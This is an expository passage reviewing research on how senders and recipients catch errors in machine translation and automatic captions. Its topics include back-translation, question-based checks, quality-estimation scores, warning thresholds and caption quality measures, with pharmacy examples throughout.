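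The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. A correct decision added the doctor's confidence rating divided by 5 to the score, and a wrong one subtracted the same amount, so a confident mistake lowered the score five times as much as a very hesitant one. Scores apparently ran from −100 to 100. Doctors with quality labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while those with back-translations went from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a significant change.

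But back-translation worked much better on the most dangerous translations. The table shows how many doctors in each group made the right decision about six of them.

| Sentence about | Clinical risk of the translation | Right with back-translation | Right with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and three medicines for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
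| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The software's labels explain much of this. The bilingual doctors had rated nine of the 28 translations as at least a moderate risk. The software labelled two of these as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest label. A doctor who trusted the labels would have passed on several risky translations.

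The quality labels helped most with accurate translations, making doctors more willing to hand them over. Doctors who saw back-translations caught more of the bad translations but did no better overall than without help, so they probably also held back some good ones. In an emergency department, holding back a good translation causes a delay while someone finds an interpreter, but letting through a bad one could kill the patient. A score that counts both mistakes equally therefore undervalues back-translation there.

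But the sample also made back-translation look more useful than it would be day to day. Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences likely to cause trouble, and about a third of the translations carried at least a moderate risk. They cite earlier research that found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese sentences and 2% of Spanish ones. When fewer sentences are wrong, a larger share of a doctor's suspicions will be false alarms.

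Back-translation made Zouhar and colleagues' participants more confident, but the doctors who used it rated their confidence in using it at work at only 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the quality labels. The material probably explains the difference. Most of the hotel requests were translated well, so their back-translations looked fine, while the doctors kept seeing garbled medical instructions.

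### Comparing answers instead of sentences

A sender who reads a long back-translation has to find the one word that matters. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, break the comparison into questions. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the source, and a second program removes any that contradict it.
2. A language model turns the sentence and its facts into questions.
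3. Google Translate translates the output back into English.
4. The language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. The system compares each pair of answers, and any that differ point to a possible error.

Suppose the pharmacist types "Take one tablet twice a day with food for seven days", and the machine translates "with food" as "sin comida" ("without food"). The system might then produce this table (the questions are invented). The system scores each pair of answers by exact match, which gives 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and by word overlap, which gives partial credit for shared words.

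| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each time? | One | One | 1 | 1 |
| How often should you take them? | Twice a day | Twice a day | 1 | 1 |
| Should you take them with or without food? | With food | Without food | 0 | 0.5 |
| For how long? | Seven days | Seven days | 1 | 1 |

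The system can also average the scores:

AskQE score = (sum of the similarity scores for all pairs of answers) ÷ number of questions

This gives 0.75 for exact matches and 0.875 for word overlap. Either score could be mistaken for that of a good translation, because three correct answers outweigh the dangerous one. Exact matching would also give 0.75 if the food instruction were right and the back-translation had "two times a day" instead of "twice a day". The pharmacist can immediately tell these cases apart by reading the answers, but not from the score alone.

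AskQE relies on back-translation, so it can miss the same errors. If "Tome once al día" comes back as "Take once a day", every answer matches. The "tit for tat" example shows that back-translation can hide errors, although Ki and colleagues argue that a good return system is unlikely to do so and would at worst make the check too cautious. AskQE also generates its questions only from the source, so there may be no question about an instruction that the translator added on a new subject. In Ki and colleagues' tests, it had difficulty with added words that changed only the strength of a description.

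They also tested the scores on medical translations with naturally occurring errors. A statistical procedure accepted or rejected each translation, and its decisions agreed with professional annotations 75.75% of the time. The best of the other automatic measures, which compared the source directly with the back-translation, reached 68.85%.

These decisions were automated, and the result is weaker than it looks. Ki and colleagues also tried rejecting a translation only when its mismatched answers passed a fixed limit. Accuracy rose from 42.16% with a limit of one mismatch to 74.19% with a limit of five. The system asked an average of only 3.4 questions per translation, so with a limit of five it must have accepted almost every translation. Accepting all of them would therefore probably have scored about as well as AskQE's best method.

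### Which kind of help people use best

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested AskQE's tables on people. They asked 72 English speakers in the United States, none with more than basic Spanish, to imagine sharing official Covid-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged whether each of 20 translated sentences was safe to share or needed checking by a bilingual person. Bilingual annotators had classed ten of them as safe and ten as unsafe.

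Participants judged each sentence first without help and then with one of four aids. One group saw probable errors highlighted in the Spanish, and another read a short assessment by a language model. A third group saw a back-translation, and the fourth saw AskQE's questions and answers, with matching answers in orange and the others in blue.

| Aid | Right before the aid | Right with the aid | Right about safe translations | Right about unsafe translations | Changed from right to wrong |
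|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Language model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

The third and fourth columns of figures show decisions made with the aid. Without it, participants correctly judged only 50.9% of the unsafe translations, about the same as chance.

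Accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points with the question-and-answer tables and by 11.3 with back-translation. Ki and colleagues conclude that the tables helped most. People who used them made the best decisions, but they had also done better before they saw any help, and the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. AskQE's tables also took about 2.7 times as long to generate as the back-translations, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer them for a short sentence. They may be more useful for a long one, where a single wrong word is easier to overlook.

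In the study, back-translation prevented some mistakes and caused others. Participants initially accepted an unsafe translation 89 times. After seeing the back-translation, they held it back in 37 of those cases but still accepted it in the other 52. They had correctly held back an unsafe translation 91 times, but then decided to share it in 16 of those cases. False alarms were less common. Participants had correctly decided to share a safe translation 125 times, and they switched to holding it back in 10 of those cases.

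People who saw back-translations still approved 38% of the unsafe sentences. It isn't clear whether the back-translations hid the errors or the participants missed them. Missing them seems likely to have played a large part, because the researchers had planted the errors in human translations. Google Translate, which produced the back-translations, hadn't made these errors and so had no particular tendency to undo them. Most were also obvious changes of meaning, such as an added "not". A pharmacist who uses the same app in both directions might therefore do worse than these participants.

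The language model's assessments helped people spot unsafe translations about as well as the question-and-answer tables did, but they led people to abandon correct decisions nearly twice as often as back-translations did. People still rated all three aids other than highlighting equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. Unlike a back-translation, a confident assessment encourages readers to adopt the machine's judgement instead of forming their own.

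### Confirming each sentence before delivery

All these aids are optional, and a busy pharmacist may ignore them. Mark Seligman and Mike Dillinger of Spoken Translation, a company in California, took another approach with Converser for Healthcare, which holds each sentence until the speaker has approved it. Users first read and correct the transcript of what they said, so that recognition errors do not reach the translator. They then check the translation. *Behind the scenes in an interactive speech translation system* (Seligman and Dillinger, 2014) describes tools for this, including "semantically controlled back-translation" and a way to choose the intended meaning of an ambiguous word.

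The name suggests that the back-translation is tied to the meanings the system chose when it first translated the sentence. If so, a pharmacist who asked about a cold would read "cold" in the back-translation, because the system would reuse the meaning it had chosen for "constipada". The pharmacist could also prevent the eye-drop mistake by marking "right" as the opposite of "left" before the system produced the Spanish, which is more reliable than trying to spot the mistake afterwards.

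Unlike the systems that ask a question only when their confidence is low, this design can catch errors made with high confidence. But the speaker has to check every sentence, including the harmless ones. If the transcript and the back-translation each take four seconds to read, a pharmacist who speaks 20 times in a consultation would spend nearly three minutes reading while the customer waits. Corrections take longer. In the experiment with web forms, people needed a median of 49 seconds per message, which would come to more than 16 minutes for 20 messages.

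In *Usability Issues in an Interactive Speech-to-Speech Translation System for Healthcare*, Seligman and Dillinger (2006) describe "Translation Shortcuts", which store a sentence once someone has checked it so that later users can send it without checking it again. They report that this makes conversations considerably faster without a loss of accuracy. It suits hospitals and pharmacies, where staff give the same instructions many times a day. However, an error missed in the first check will reach every later patient who receives that sentence.

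The system had its main trial in 2011 at the San Francisco Medical Center of Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare organisation. MultiLingual's *Automatic interpretation for health care* reports that the developers had emphasised checking and correction because mistakes could be serious, and that the trial ended with an independent evaluation. *Adjusting Interaction Levels in a Speech Translation System for Healthcare* (Seligman and Dillinger, 2015) describes how the developers afterwards let users adjust how much checking the system required. This suggests that checking everything was too slow for at least some of the work.

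If the level of checking is adjustable, someone has to decide which sentences to check. A pharmacist might skip the check for "Good morning" and keep it for anything with a dose, a name or a "not" in it. She is less likely to notice that a casual remark, such as "You'll be fine without them", can also be dangerous if the machine drops a word.

### Sentences translated in advance

The most reliable way to avoid errors in back-translation is to use a fixed-phrase translator, which doesn't need it. People translate a set of questions and instructions in advance, and a doctor can send only those. She reads each one in her own language and knows what the patient will hear, because a person has already matched it with its translation.

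Older fixed-phrase translators made doctors search through menus or by keyword, which was slow and made the conversation artificial. In *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings*, Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues describe BabelDr, which Geneva University and Geneva University Hospitals developed for emergency patients who share no language with the staff. The doctor speaks in her own words, the system looks for the stored sentence closest in meaning, and she confirms it before the patient receives its translation.

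A limited set of sentences can reduce accuracy as well as choice. In an invented example, a doctor asks, "Does your chest hurt when you breathe in?" and BabelDr offers "Do you have chest pain?" She can see the error because the sentence is in her own language, but she may still accept it because it is close and the patient is waiting. The patient then answers a broader question than the one she meant to ask, and she may read too much into a "yes".

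Studies so far provide better evidence of what people like than of what they understand. Several have found that doctors and patients tend to prefer fixed-phrase translators to general ones such as Google Translate. MedPath's *Evaluation of an Innovative Speech-enabled Translator in Emergency Settings* records a completed study of BabelDr in the Geneva emergency department, with a planned 42 participants. The patients understood no French, and the study surveyed satisfaction, performance and technical features. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, since a patient who misunderstood a question may still be happy with the conversation.

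Fixed phrases work best for questions that a patient can answer by nodding, pointing or giving a number. They are much less useful for an open question such as "What happened?", because the patient's answer will not be among the stored sentences. They also cannot cover an unusual diagnosis or a worried relative's questions.

A system can combine the two methods. *Speech and Translation Technologies* describes designs, including a Converser prototype, that first look for a stored translation close enough to what the user said and use machine translation only if they find none. A doctor is then not limited to the stored sentences, but she needs to know which kind of translation she is sending. If both look the same on her screen, she may wrongly trust a machine translation as much as a stored one.

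## Quality scores, highlighted errors and visible transcripts

A sender who reads a back-translation still has to find the error herself. Quality estimation (QE), the software behind the labels that some of the doctors saw, compares the source with the output and predicts how good the translation is. If the pharmacist says "You can't take these tablets with milk" and the Spanish translation leaves out the "no", a system with QE could warn her or the customer that something may be wrong, even if neither can read the other's language.

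Han, Duh and Carpuat (2024), in *SpeechQE*, write the score as a function of two inputs. For a typed message, these are the source text and the output:

score = QE(source text, output)

For speech, the software can either transcribe the audio first or work from the audio directly:

score = QE(transcript of the audio, output)

score = QE(audio, output)

If the recogniser writes "can" for "can't", neither a back-translation nor a quality score based on that transcript will reveal the error. Software that works from the audio has a chance of detecting it.

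### How the software learns to rate translations

Developers train QE models on translations that people have already judged. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2024) trained *xCOMET* on about a million translations, in 36 language pairs, that each had an overall rating for adequacy and fluency. They also used another 194,000 examples, in 14 language pairs, in which people, mostly professional translators, had marked individual errors as minor, major or critical.

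For each translation, the model predicts a score for the whole sentence and a label for every word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce a combined error:

error = (1 − λ) × (human score − predicted score)² + λ × error in the word labels

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the labels count. Guerreiro and colleagues trained the model on sentence scores alone, then mostly on labels, and finally gave sentence scores more weight again.

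A model trained in this way predicts the rating a person would give a translation, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the translation has an 80% chance of being right.

### Marking the suspect words

xCOMET can also show where the problem is, much as captions can mark words that the recogniser was unsure of. It joins neighbouring words with error labels into one marked passage, which takes the most serious label in it. It then turns the marked errors into a score:

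penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

score = (25 − penalty) ÷ 25, or 0 if the penalty is 25 or more

Suppose the model marks one critical error in "Puede tomar estas pastillas con leche", which tells the customer that milk is fine. The score is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. If it marks two minor errors in "No poder tomar este pastillas con leche", which is clumsy but keeps the warning, the score is 0.92. But a long message with ten minor errors would also get 0.6, so the marked words tell the pharmacist more than the number does. (xCOMET's final score combines this figure with the model's direct predictions for the sentence.)

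The labels apply only to words in the translation. When the translator drops "no", there is no wrong word to mark, so the model would have to mark "Puede" instead. *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) cites earlier work showing that rating software has trouble with omissions and with fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

Training data also contains few of the most dangerous errors. In the largest set of marked translations used for xCOMET, only 1% of the errors were critical. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore added examples with planted errors and nearly 18,000 hallucinations, most of them artificial. They made the artificial ones by swapping in a different sentence or repeating a phrase up to ten times. They report that xCOMET caught most of the critical errors in their stress tests.

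Training examples with small errors are harder to make than those with large ones. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier trained their model, HydraQE, partly on translations that they had damaged automatically, for example by cutting 30–60% of the words from a sentence. They avoided changing just one or two words because such a change can reverse the meaning or hardly matter, which makes it difficult to score the result automatically. Dropping a "not" is one such change. HydraQE still scored poor translations too highly.

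### How well the scores match human judgement

Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, tested whether software ranked the translations of each segment in the same order as human raters did. They used about 5,560 rated segments of English conference talks that four systems had translated into German and Chinese. A result of 100 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

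| Software | Information about the source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi, a standard text model | Human transcript | 34.6 |
| COMETKiwi | Whisper transcript | 28.6 |
| Language model trained on human ratings | Audio | 40.1 |
| Language model trained on human ratings | Audio and human transcript | 49.9 |
| Language model trained on human ratings | Audio and Whisper transcript | 45.3 |

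Leaving ties aside, a result of 34.6 means the software ranked about two in three pairs of translations the same way people did, and 49.9 means about three in four. Guessing would get half right. Whisper's transcripts had a word error rate of 24.4%, so better recognition would reduce the loss. Han and colleagues also found that automatic transcripts made quality scores less accurate, for both Spanish–English and English–German.

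QE is much better at comparing whole systems than at judging individual segments, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over a whole test. In the official results of a 2026 competition, HydraQE scored 29.1 for individual segments but 96.2 out of 100 for ranking translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models also ranked systems well, but did worse on individual segments than software that had a correct translation to compare with. A hospital choosing between two apps can therefore trust QE more than a pharmacist checking a single sentence can.

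Some models that score translations barely use the source. When Züfle and colleagues replaced each recording with an unrelated one, two of their own models that received the source only as audio lost just 2.4 of 17.8 points and 3.1 of 20.1, so they must have based their scores almost entirely on the translation. The audio-only version of the language model lost 25.5 of its 40.1 points, so the language model did use the recording.

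None of the software reliably detected errors that depend on how a person speaks. Züfle and colleagues tested pairs of translations in which only one matched the speaker's gender, emphasis, intonation or emotion. Even models with access to the audio did no better than chance, and telling them to pay attention to the voice didn't consistently help. QE probably won't flag a translation that loses the pharmacist's stress on "these".

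The language model in these tests was Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model from 2025, so newer and larger models may well do better. It rated translations by other systems, so the tests do not show how well a model can judge its own work. A chatbot that misreads "the right eye" when it translates may misread it again when it checks, so it is probably safer to check with a different model, as with back-translation.

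### Turning a score into a warning

The simplest warning system shows a warning whenever the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.8. A suitable threshold is hard to guess from the scores alone. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) converted xCOMET scores to a scale from 1 to 6 for an experiment. Scores below 0.60 became a 1, and only scores of at least 0.98 became a 6. A score of 0.85, which sounds high, became a 3.

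The same threshold can also work differently across languages. HydraQE makes three separate predictions, one of which tended to be higher for German and another for Chinese. A developer therefore has to check real translations in each language and count how many at each score are seriously wrong.

Even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false warnings. Suppose that 1,000 turns in pharmacy conversations contain 30 critical errors, and that the software flags 70% of these errors and 10% of the good turns. (All these figures are invented.)

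| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| No critical error | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

The software catches 21 errors and misses nine, but it also gives 97 false alarms. The share of warnings that are right is:

21 ÷ (21 + 97) ≈ 18%

Fewer than one in five warnings would be correct, because 10% of the 970 good turns is far more than 70% of the 30 turns with critical errors. A consultation of 40 turns would produce nearly five warnings, about four of them false, and roughly one consultation in three would contain an error that the software missed. The absence of a warning would still lower the chance of a critical error in a turn from 3% to about 1%.

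If the translator improves and the detector doesn't, a smaller share of the detector's warnings will be right. With only five critical errors in 1,000 turns, that share would be about 3%. It is higher in tests that use many bad translations. In the doctors' experiment, where about a third of the translations were risky, about three in four of this detector's warnings would be right. A hospital that bought the software because of such a test would find the warnings less reliable than it expected.

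### Choosing a threshold by the cost of a miss

People who get many false warnings tend to stop responding to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. A pharmacist who has repeated herself because of four false warnings in one consultation may dismiss the fifth without reading it.

A stricter setting gives fewer warnings but misses more errors. For example, it might flag half of the critical errors and only 2% of the good turns.

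| Per 1,000 turns | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 21 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 9 | 15 |
| False alarms | 97 | 19 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 18% | 44% |

The better setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

total cost = missed errors × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

The sensitive setting catches six more errors but raises 78 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a needless check takes ten seconds, a miss only has to be worse than a delay of about two minutes, which is easily true of a wrong dose but not of a clumsy greeting. The system could therefore use the sensitive setting for turns that contain a number, a drug name or a negation, and the strict one for the rest. It would have to look for these words in both languages, because the translator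 may have dropped the negation.

But the calculation assumes that the pharmacist acts on every warning. If she acts on only half of the warnings from the sensitive setting and 90% of those from the strict one, she catches 10.5 errors with the sensitive setting and 13.5 with the strict one. The strict setting is then better no matter how harmful a missed error is.

For a single turn, the same reasoning gives a general rule. A check is worthwhile when:

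chance of an error > cost of a needless check ÷ (cost of a needless check + loss avoided by catching an error)

The rule also assumes that the check will reveal the error, which merely repeating the sentence may not do.

### Keywords and two translations

Other aids help the recipient without indicating whether the translation is correct. In 2013, Ge Gao and colleagues tested highlighting keywords in machine-translated conversations, and in 2015 they tested giving people two machine translations of the same message. In *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Robertson, Deng and colleagues cite both among experiments showing that extra information of this kind can make messages easier to understand.

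Keyword highlighting directs attention to the important words, whether or not they are correct. If the machine highlights "leche" in a sentence that has lost its "no", the customer will notice the word for milk but not the missing "no". Showing translations from two systems can reveal more, because she can see where they differ without knowing any English. If one reads "No puede tomar estas pastillas con leche" and the other reads "Puede tomar estas pastillas con leche", she can ask which is right. When both systems make the same mistake, however, the matching translations will reassure her.

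Some people already check machine translations themselves. Robertson and colleagues surveyed people online in August 2020 and analysed 119 responses from regular users of machine translation. Some compared the output of several tools, and others looked words up or used back-translation. These methods took time, and most required leaving the translation app.

Robertson and colleagues also describe TranslatorBot, a prototype chatbot that runs several checks during a conversation. It warns the sender if a message is very long or contains words that change when the system translates them into other languages and back. It warns about the translation if a QE model predicts poor quality, if an unusual word seems to be missing, or if the emotional tone seems to have changed. The chatbot can give this information automatically or wait until someone asks, depending on how serious the problem looks.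 Each added check can catch errors that the others miss, but it also adds false alarms.

### Highlights compared with transcripts

In 2026, Han and colleagues tested whether people can learn when to trust a speech translation system, and which kind of help works best for teaching them. They recruited 45 people online, most of them proficient in English. Each person worked through 16 short passages of spoken French, each with a multiple-choice question. Whisper had translated the passages into English text, sentence by sentence.

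A language model, rather than the participants, answered the questions using only the English text, so that nobody could rely on general knowledge. The participants decided which sentences to replace with a professional translation before the model answered. In 11 of the 16 passages, a translation error would lead the model to a wrong answer unless they replaced the right sentence. The other five needed no changes.

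A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share of those points for each sentence replaced. In a passage of four sentences, replacing one left nine points, and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost six points. A player would finish with −6 by replacing nothing and 0 by replacing everything. If every passage had four sentences and no more than one serious error, a perfect player would score 159.

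These rewards determine how likely a serious error must be for each replacement to be worthwhile. Suppose a participant suspects one of four sentences and trusts the others. Replacing the suspect sentence guarantees nine points, while leaving it earns 12 if it is good and loses six if it is bad. Replacing it is worthwhile if the chance of a serious error is above one in six, or about 17%. The pharmacy detector's warnings, which are right 18% of the time, would barely be worth acting on in this game.

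Thirteen participants had basic French, 18 had intermediate French and 14 were fluent. Han and colleagues grouped them by self-assessment, then moved some up or down according to how closely their ratings of sample translations matched xCOMET's. A third of the participants had no aid, another third saw an automatic French transcript under the audio, and the rest saw probable errors highlighted in the English.

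| Aid | Basic French: score | Intermediate: score | Fluent: score | Everyone: score | Everyone: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlights led to the most right answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced whatever sentence contained a highlight. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance. Judging by the scoring rules, people with highlights must have replaced about 50% of the text in passages that ended in a right answer, compared with 38% for those with transcripts and 35% for those without help.

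Whether it was a mistake depends on how serious an error is. If people had lost about 16 points for a wrong answer instead of six, and had behaved the same way, those with highlights would have scored as well as those without help. For them to match the people with transcripts, the penalty would have had to be about 41 points. A hospital might accept many unnecessary calls to an interpreter to avoid one wrong dose.

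Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts are better for learning where the system fails. A participant who sees a misheard word in the French transcript can understand why the English went wrong, and may recognise the same kind of error later. But most of the evidence comes from the intermediate group, the only one in which the researchers tested whether the aids differed significantly. Those comparisons involved five people without help, six with transcripts and seven with highlights. In the basic and fluent groups, people with transcripts scored lower than people without any aid. The researchers suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully. They also compared the aids by total score, not by how quickly people improved with each one.

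Participants improved with practice, except those with basic French. Over the 16 passages, intermediate speakers scored about 0.20 points higher with each new question and fluent speakers about 0.16 points higher, while the basic group's scores stayed flat. The basic group's share of right answers rose slightly, but only because they replaced more sentences.

People learned most easily from English that was unnatural or incomplete. When asked what they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnatural, word-for-word translation. Practice may therefore help people least with catching the fluent errors they already tend to miss.

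The comparison also favoured the highlights, because xCOMET produced them using a correct English text, which no system has in a live conversation. Without that text, the highlights would miss more errors and mark more correct words. The transcripts came from the same model that translated the speech, so a real product could show them as the experiment did.

The pharmacist doesn't need a quality score to check a transcript of her own words. The customer has only the highlights, and a highlight on "Puede" shows only that the word is doubtful. She could point to it and look puzzled, which would at least give the pharmacist a reason to rephrase the sentence.

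## Errors in captions, dictation and synthetic voices within one language

Two people who share a language can lose part of a message in the same way. Suppose a deaf customer reads live captions on her phone while a pharmacist talks. The pharmacist says "You can't take these tablets with milk", but the caption reads "You can take these tablets with milk". The customer reads English but didn't hear the sentence, and the pharmacist can't see the screen, so neither is likely to notice the error.

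The pharmacist could correct this error without a back-translation or a quality score if she saw the screen. Because she can't see it, the customer has to notice the problem and ask about it.

### Which errors a caption reader can notice

MITRE, the organisation behind the 2002 translating messenger, convened a working group on captioned telephone calls in 2023. The group's report, *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), describes a scheme called VIME that sorts errors partly by whether a reader is likely to notice them. The examples in the table are invented.

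| Type | Meaning | Spoken | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Confuses the reader or draws attention to the captions | "these tablets" | "these cabinets" |
| Invisible | Changes the meaning, but is grammatical and fits the conversation | "You can't take these" | "You can take these" |
| Essential | Gives a wrong detail in the right form, such as a time, name or amount | "Come back at 4:15" | "Come back at 4:50" |
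| Minor | Changes one word without changing the meaning | "these tablets" | "those tablets" |

In MITRE's example, leaving "not" out of "I am not allergic to penicillin" raises the word error rate no more than leaving out "am". VIME separates the two errors but has no weighting for how much more an invisible error should count.

Caption readers can often also use the speaker's face and whatever they can hear to catch errors, and this evidence helps most when the captions arrive promptly. MITRE adds that people on the telephone expect an answer within a short time, which varies between cultures. A reader whose captions lag must either leave an awkward silence or answer before she has read everything.

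If the customer suspects an error and can speak, she can ask "With milk?" in her own voice, and the pharmacist will hear it correctly. Repair is simpler than in a translated conversation because only the answer passes through the recogniser. The pharmacist can also nod or write the answer down.

Someone reading captions may blame the speaker for an error instead of asking about it. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kadoma and colleagues in which subtitle errors lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content.

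Caption errors are harder to catch in group calls. The reader has to know who said each sentence, and captions without names can join one person's question to another's answer. When two people talk at once, the recogniser may miss what one of them says. Asking someone to repeat a sentence interrupts several hearing people who followed the conversation without trouble, so a deaf participant has more reason to leave a doubtful caption unquestioned.

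### Marking the words the recogniser doubts

Many recognisers give each word a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Captions could use these scores to warn readers, for example by changing the look of doubtful words. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked deaf and hard-of-hearing people about this in two studies, with 21 and 107 participants. The participants preferred the unmarked captions they were used to. They were interested in seeing the recogniser's confidence, but worried that changes in the text would be distracting. These preferences don't show whether marks would have helped anyone catch an error.

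Newer evidence gives little reason to expect confidence marks to help much. Like warnings based on quality scores, they need a threshold. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that confidence scores rise and fall with accuracy, but that any threshold tends to miss many errors or flag many correct words. People were no more efficient at correcting transcripts with the marks than without them, and they didn't find the marks helpful.

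A person correcting a transcript can replay the recording at each mark, but a deaf reader can only ask the speaker, so she has to interrupt to check every false alarm. The errors she most needs to know about may also go unmarked, because "can" fits the pharmacist's sentence as well as "can't" does.

### Letting the speaker see and correct the captions

A pharmacist who can see the captions can correct them as she talks, but being captioned may also change how she speaks. In *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings*, Seita, Albusays and colleagues (2018) recorded hearing people talking with deaf or hard-of-hearing partners, with and without an automatic captioning app. With the app, the hearing people spoke louder, which may help a recogniser, but they also spoke faster, which probably doesn't.

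Another design lets people edit the captions as they appear. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a prototype that combines live video, automatic captions and a shared text editor. Corrections improved the captions enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing focus groups to rate them as understandable. But editing was demanding, and the editors took in less of the content, so a student who corrects captions for a deaf classmate may miss part of the lecture.

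Correcting captions also takes time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people preferred word-for-word captions with a short delay to edited captions with a long delay, although they valued human editing if the delay was small.

*EvolveCaptions* (2025) covers the opposite situation, in which a deaf person speaks and the recogniser gets her words wrong. Hearing participants correct the captions during the conversation. The system then chooses short phrases containing the sounds it misrecognised, the deaf speaker records them, and the system uses the recordings to train the recogniser. Thompson and colleagues report that this live adaptation lowered error rates. It divides the work more evenly than most designs, because the hearing people find the errors and the deaf speaker supplies a few recordings. It best suits people who talk to each other regularly,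 since a customer won't want to record phrases to train the pharmacy's recogniser.

### What caption readers penalise

Thompson and colleagues ran the largest recent test of how well quality scores match readers' opinions. They recruited 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, and collected ratings of 4,832 viewings of 70 short clips from live American television. Each clip had the broadcaster's own captions, most of them probably made by people, and automatic captions from AppTek, a supplier to broadcasters. Participants saw both kinds either in time with the speech or with a typical delay. They rated the captions' quality and how much of the content they had understood on a scale from 1 to 7.

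| | Broadcasters' captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Quality, no delay | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality, with delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding, no delay | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| Understanding, with delay | 4.74 | 5.49 |
| Average delay | 8.5 seconds | 2 seconds |

Without a delay, the automatic captions had half the error rate of the broadcasters' captions but almost the same ratings. Delay mattered much more, lowering the quality ratings of the broadcasters' captions by 1.43 points, and by about two among hard-of-hearing viewers. Many of these viewers listen while they read, and late captions don't match what they are hearing. One participant found captions with mistakes easier to follow than delayed ones, unless a large piece was missing.

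The word error rate was a fair guide to viewers' ratings of the broadcasters' captions, accounting for about 47% of the variation between clips (a correlation of −0.69), but a weak guide for automatic captions, at 15% (−0.39). Regulators in Britain and Canada have adopted a more elaborate measure, NER, in which trained evaluators grade each error by its severity. It did no better, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.38. The automatic captions' NER scores varied more than the broadcasters' did, so a narrower range of quality is unlikely to explain their weaker correlations.

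Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the measures treats the two kinds of caption equally. They judge the measures against viewers' ratings, which makes sense for a service meant for those viewers. However, viewers who can't hear the speech can't mark captions down for errors they don't notice. The broadcasters' captions often left out whole passages, and viewers may notice this when people on screen are talking but no text appears. A plausible wrong word from a recogniser gives no such sign. Some of the disagreement between the measures and the ratings may therefore come from errors that the measures counted and the viewers missed. The study can't settle this, because viewers reported how much they had understood but weren't tested on it.

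### Telephone captions without a human assistant

In the United States, people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the telephone can read captions of a call while they listen. A public fund pays companies by the minute for this service, known as IP CTS, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rules. Until 2020 every call had a human assistant, who usually repeated the other person's words into a speech recogniser. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) shows how quickly companies replaced the assistants once the FCC allowed fully automatic captions.

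| Period | Share of captioned minutes with no assistant |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 15% |
| 2022 | 43.5% |
| 2023 | 74.6% |
| December 2023 | 85% |

Users increasingly chose automatic captions when they had a choice, according to the FCC, but money also drove the change. From July 2021 the fund paid $1.30 a minute for either kind. In 2023 automatic captions cost companies about $0.60 a minute and assisted captions $1.04, leaving margins of $0.70 and $0.26. Assistants also handled a substantially larger share of minutes at companies that let callers choose than at those that decided for them, so the 85% is a poor measure of what callers want.

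In 2024 the FCC introduced separate rates for automatic and assisted captions, partly so that companies would keep offering assistants. For 2026–27 it pays $0.95 a minute for automatic captions and $1.45 for assisted ones, plus $0.23 if the assistant's pay reaches a set level.

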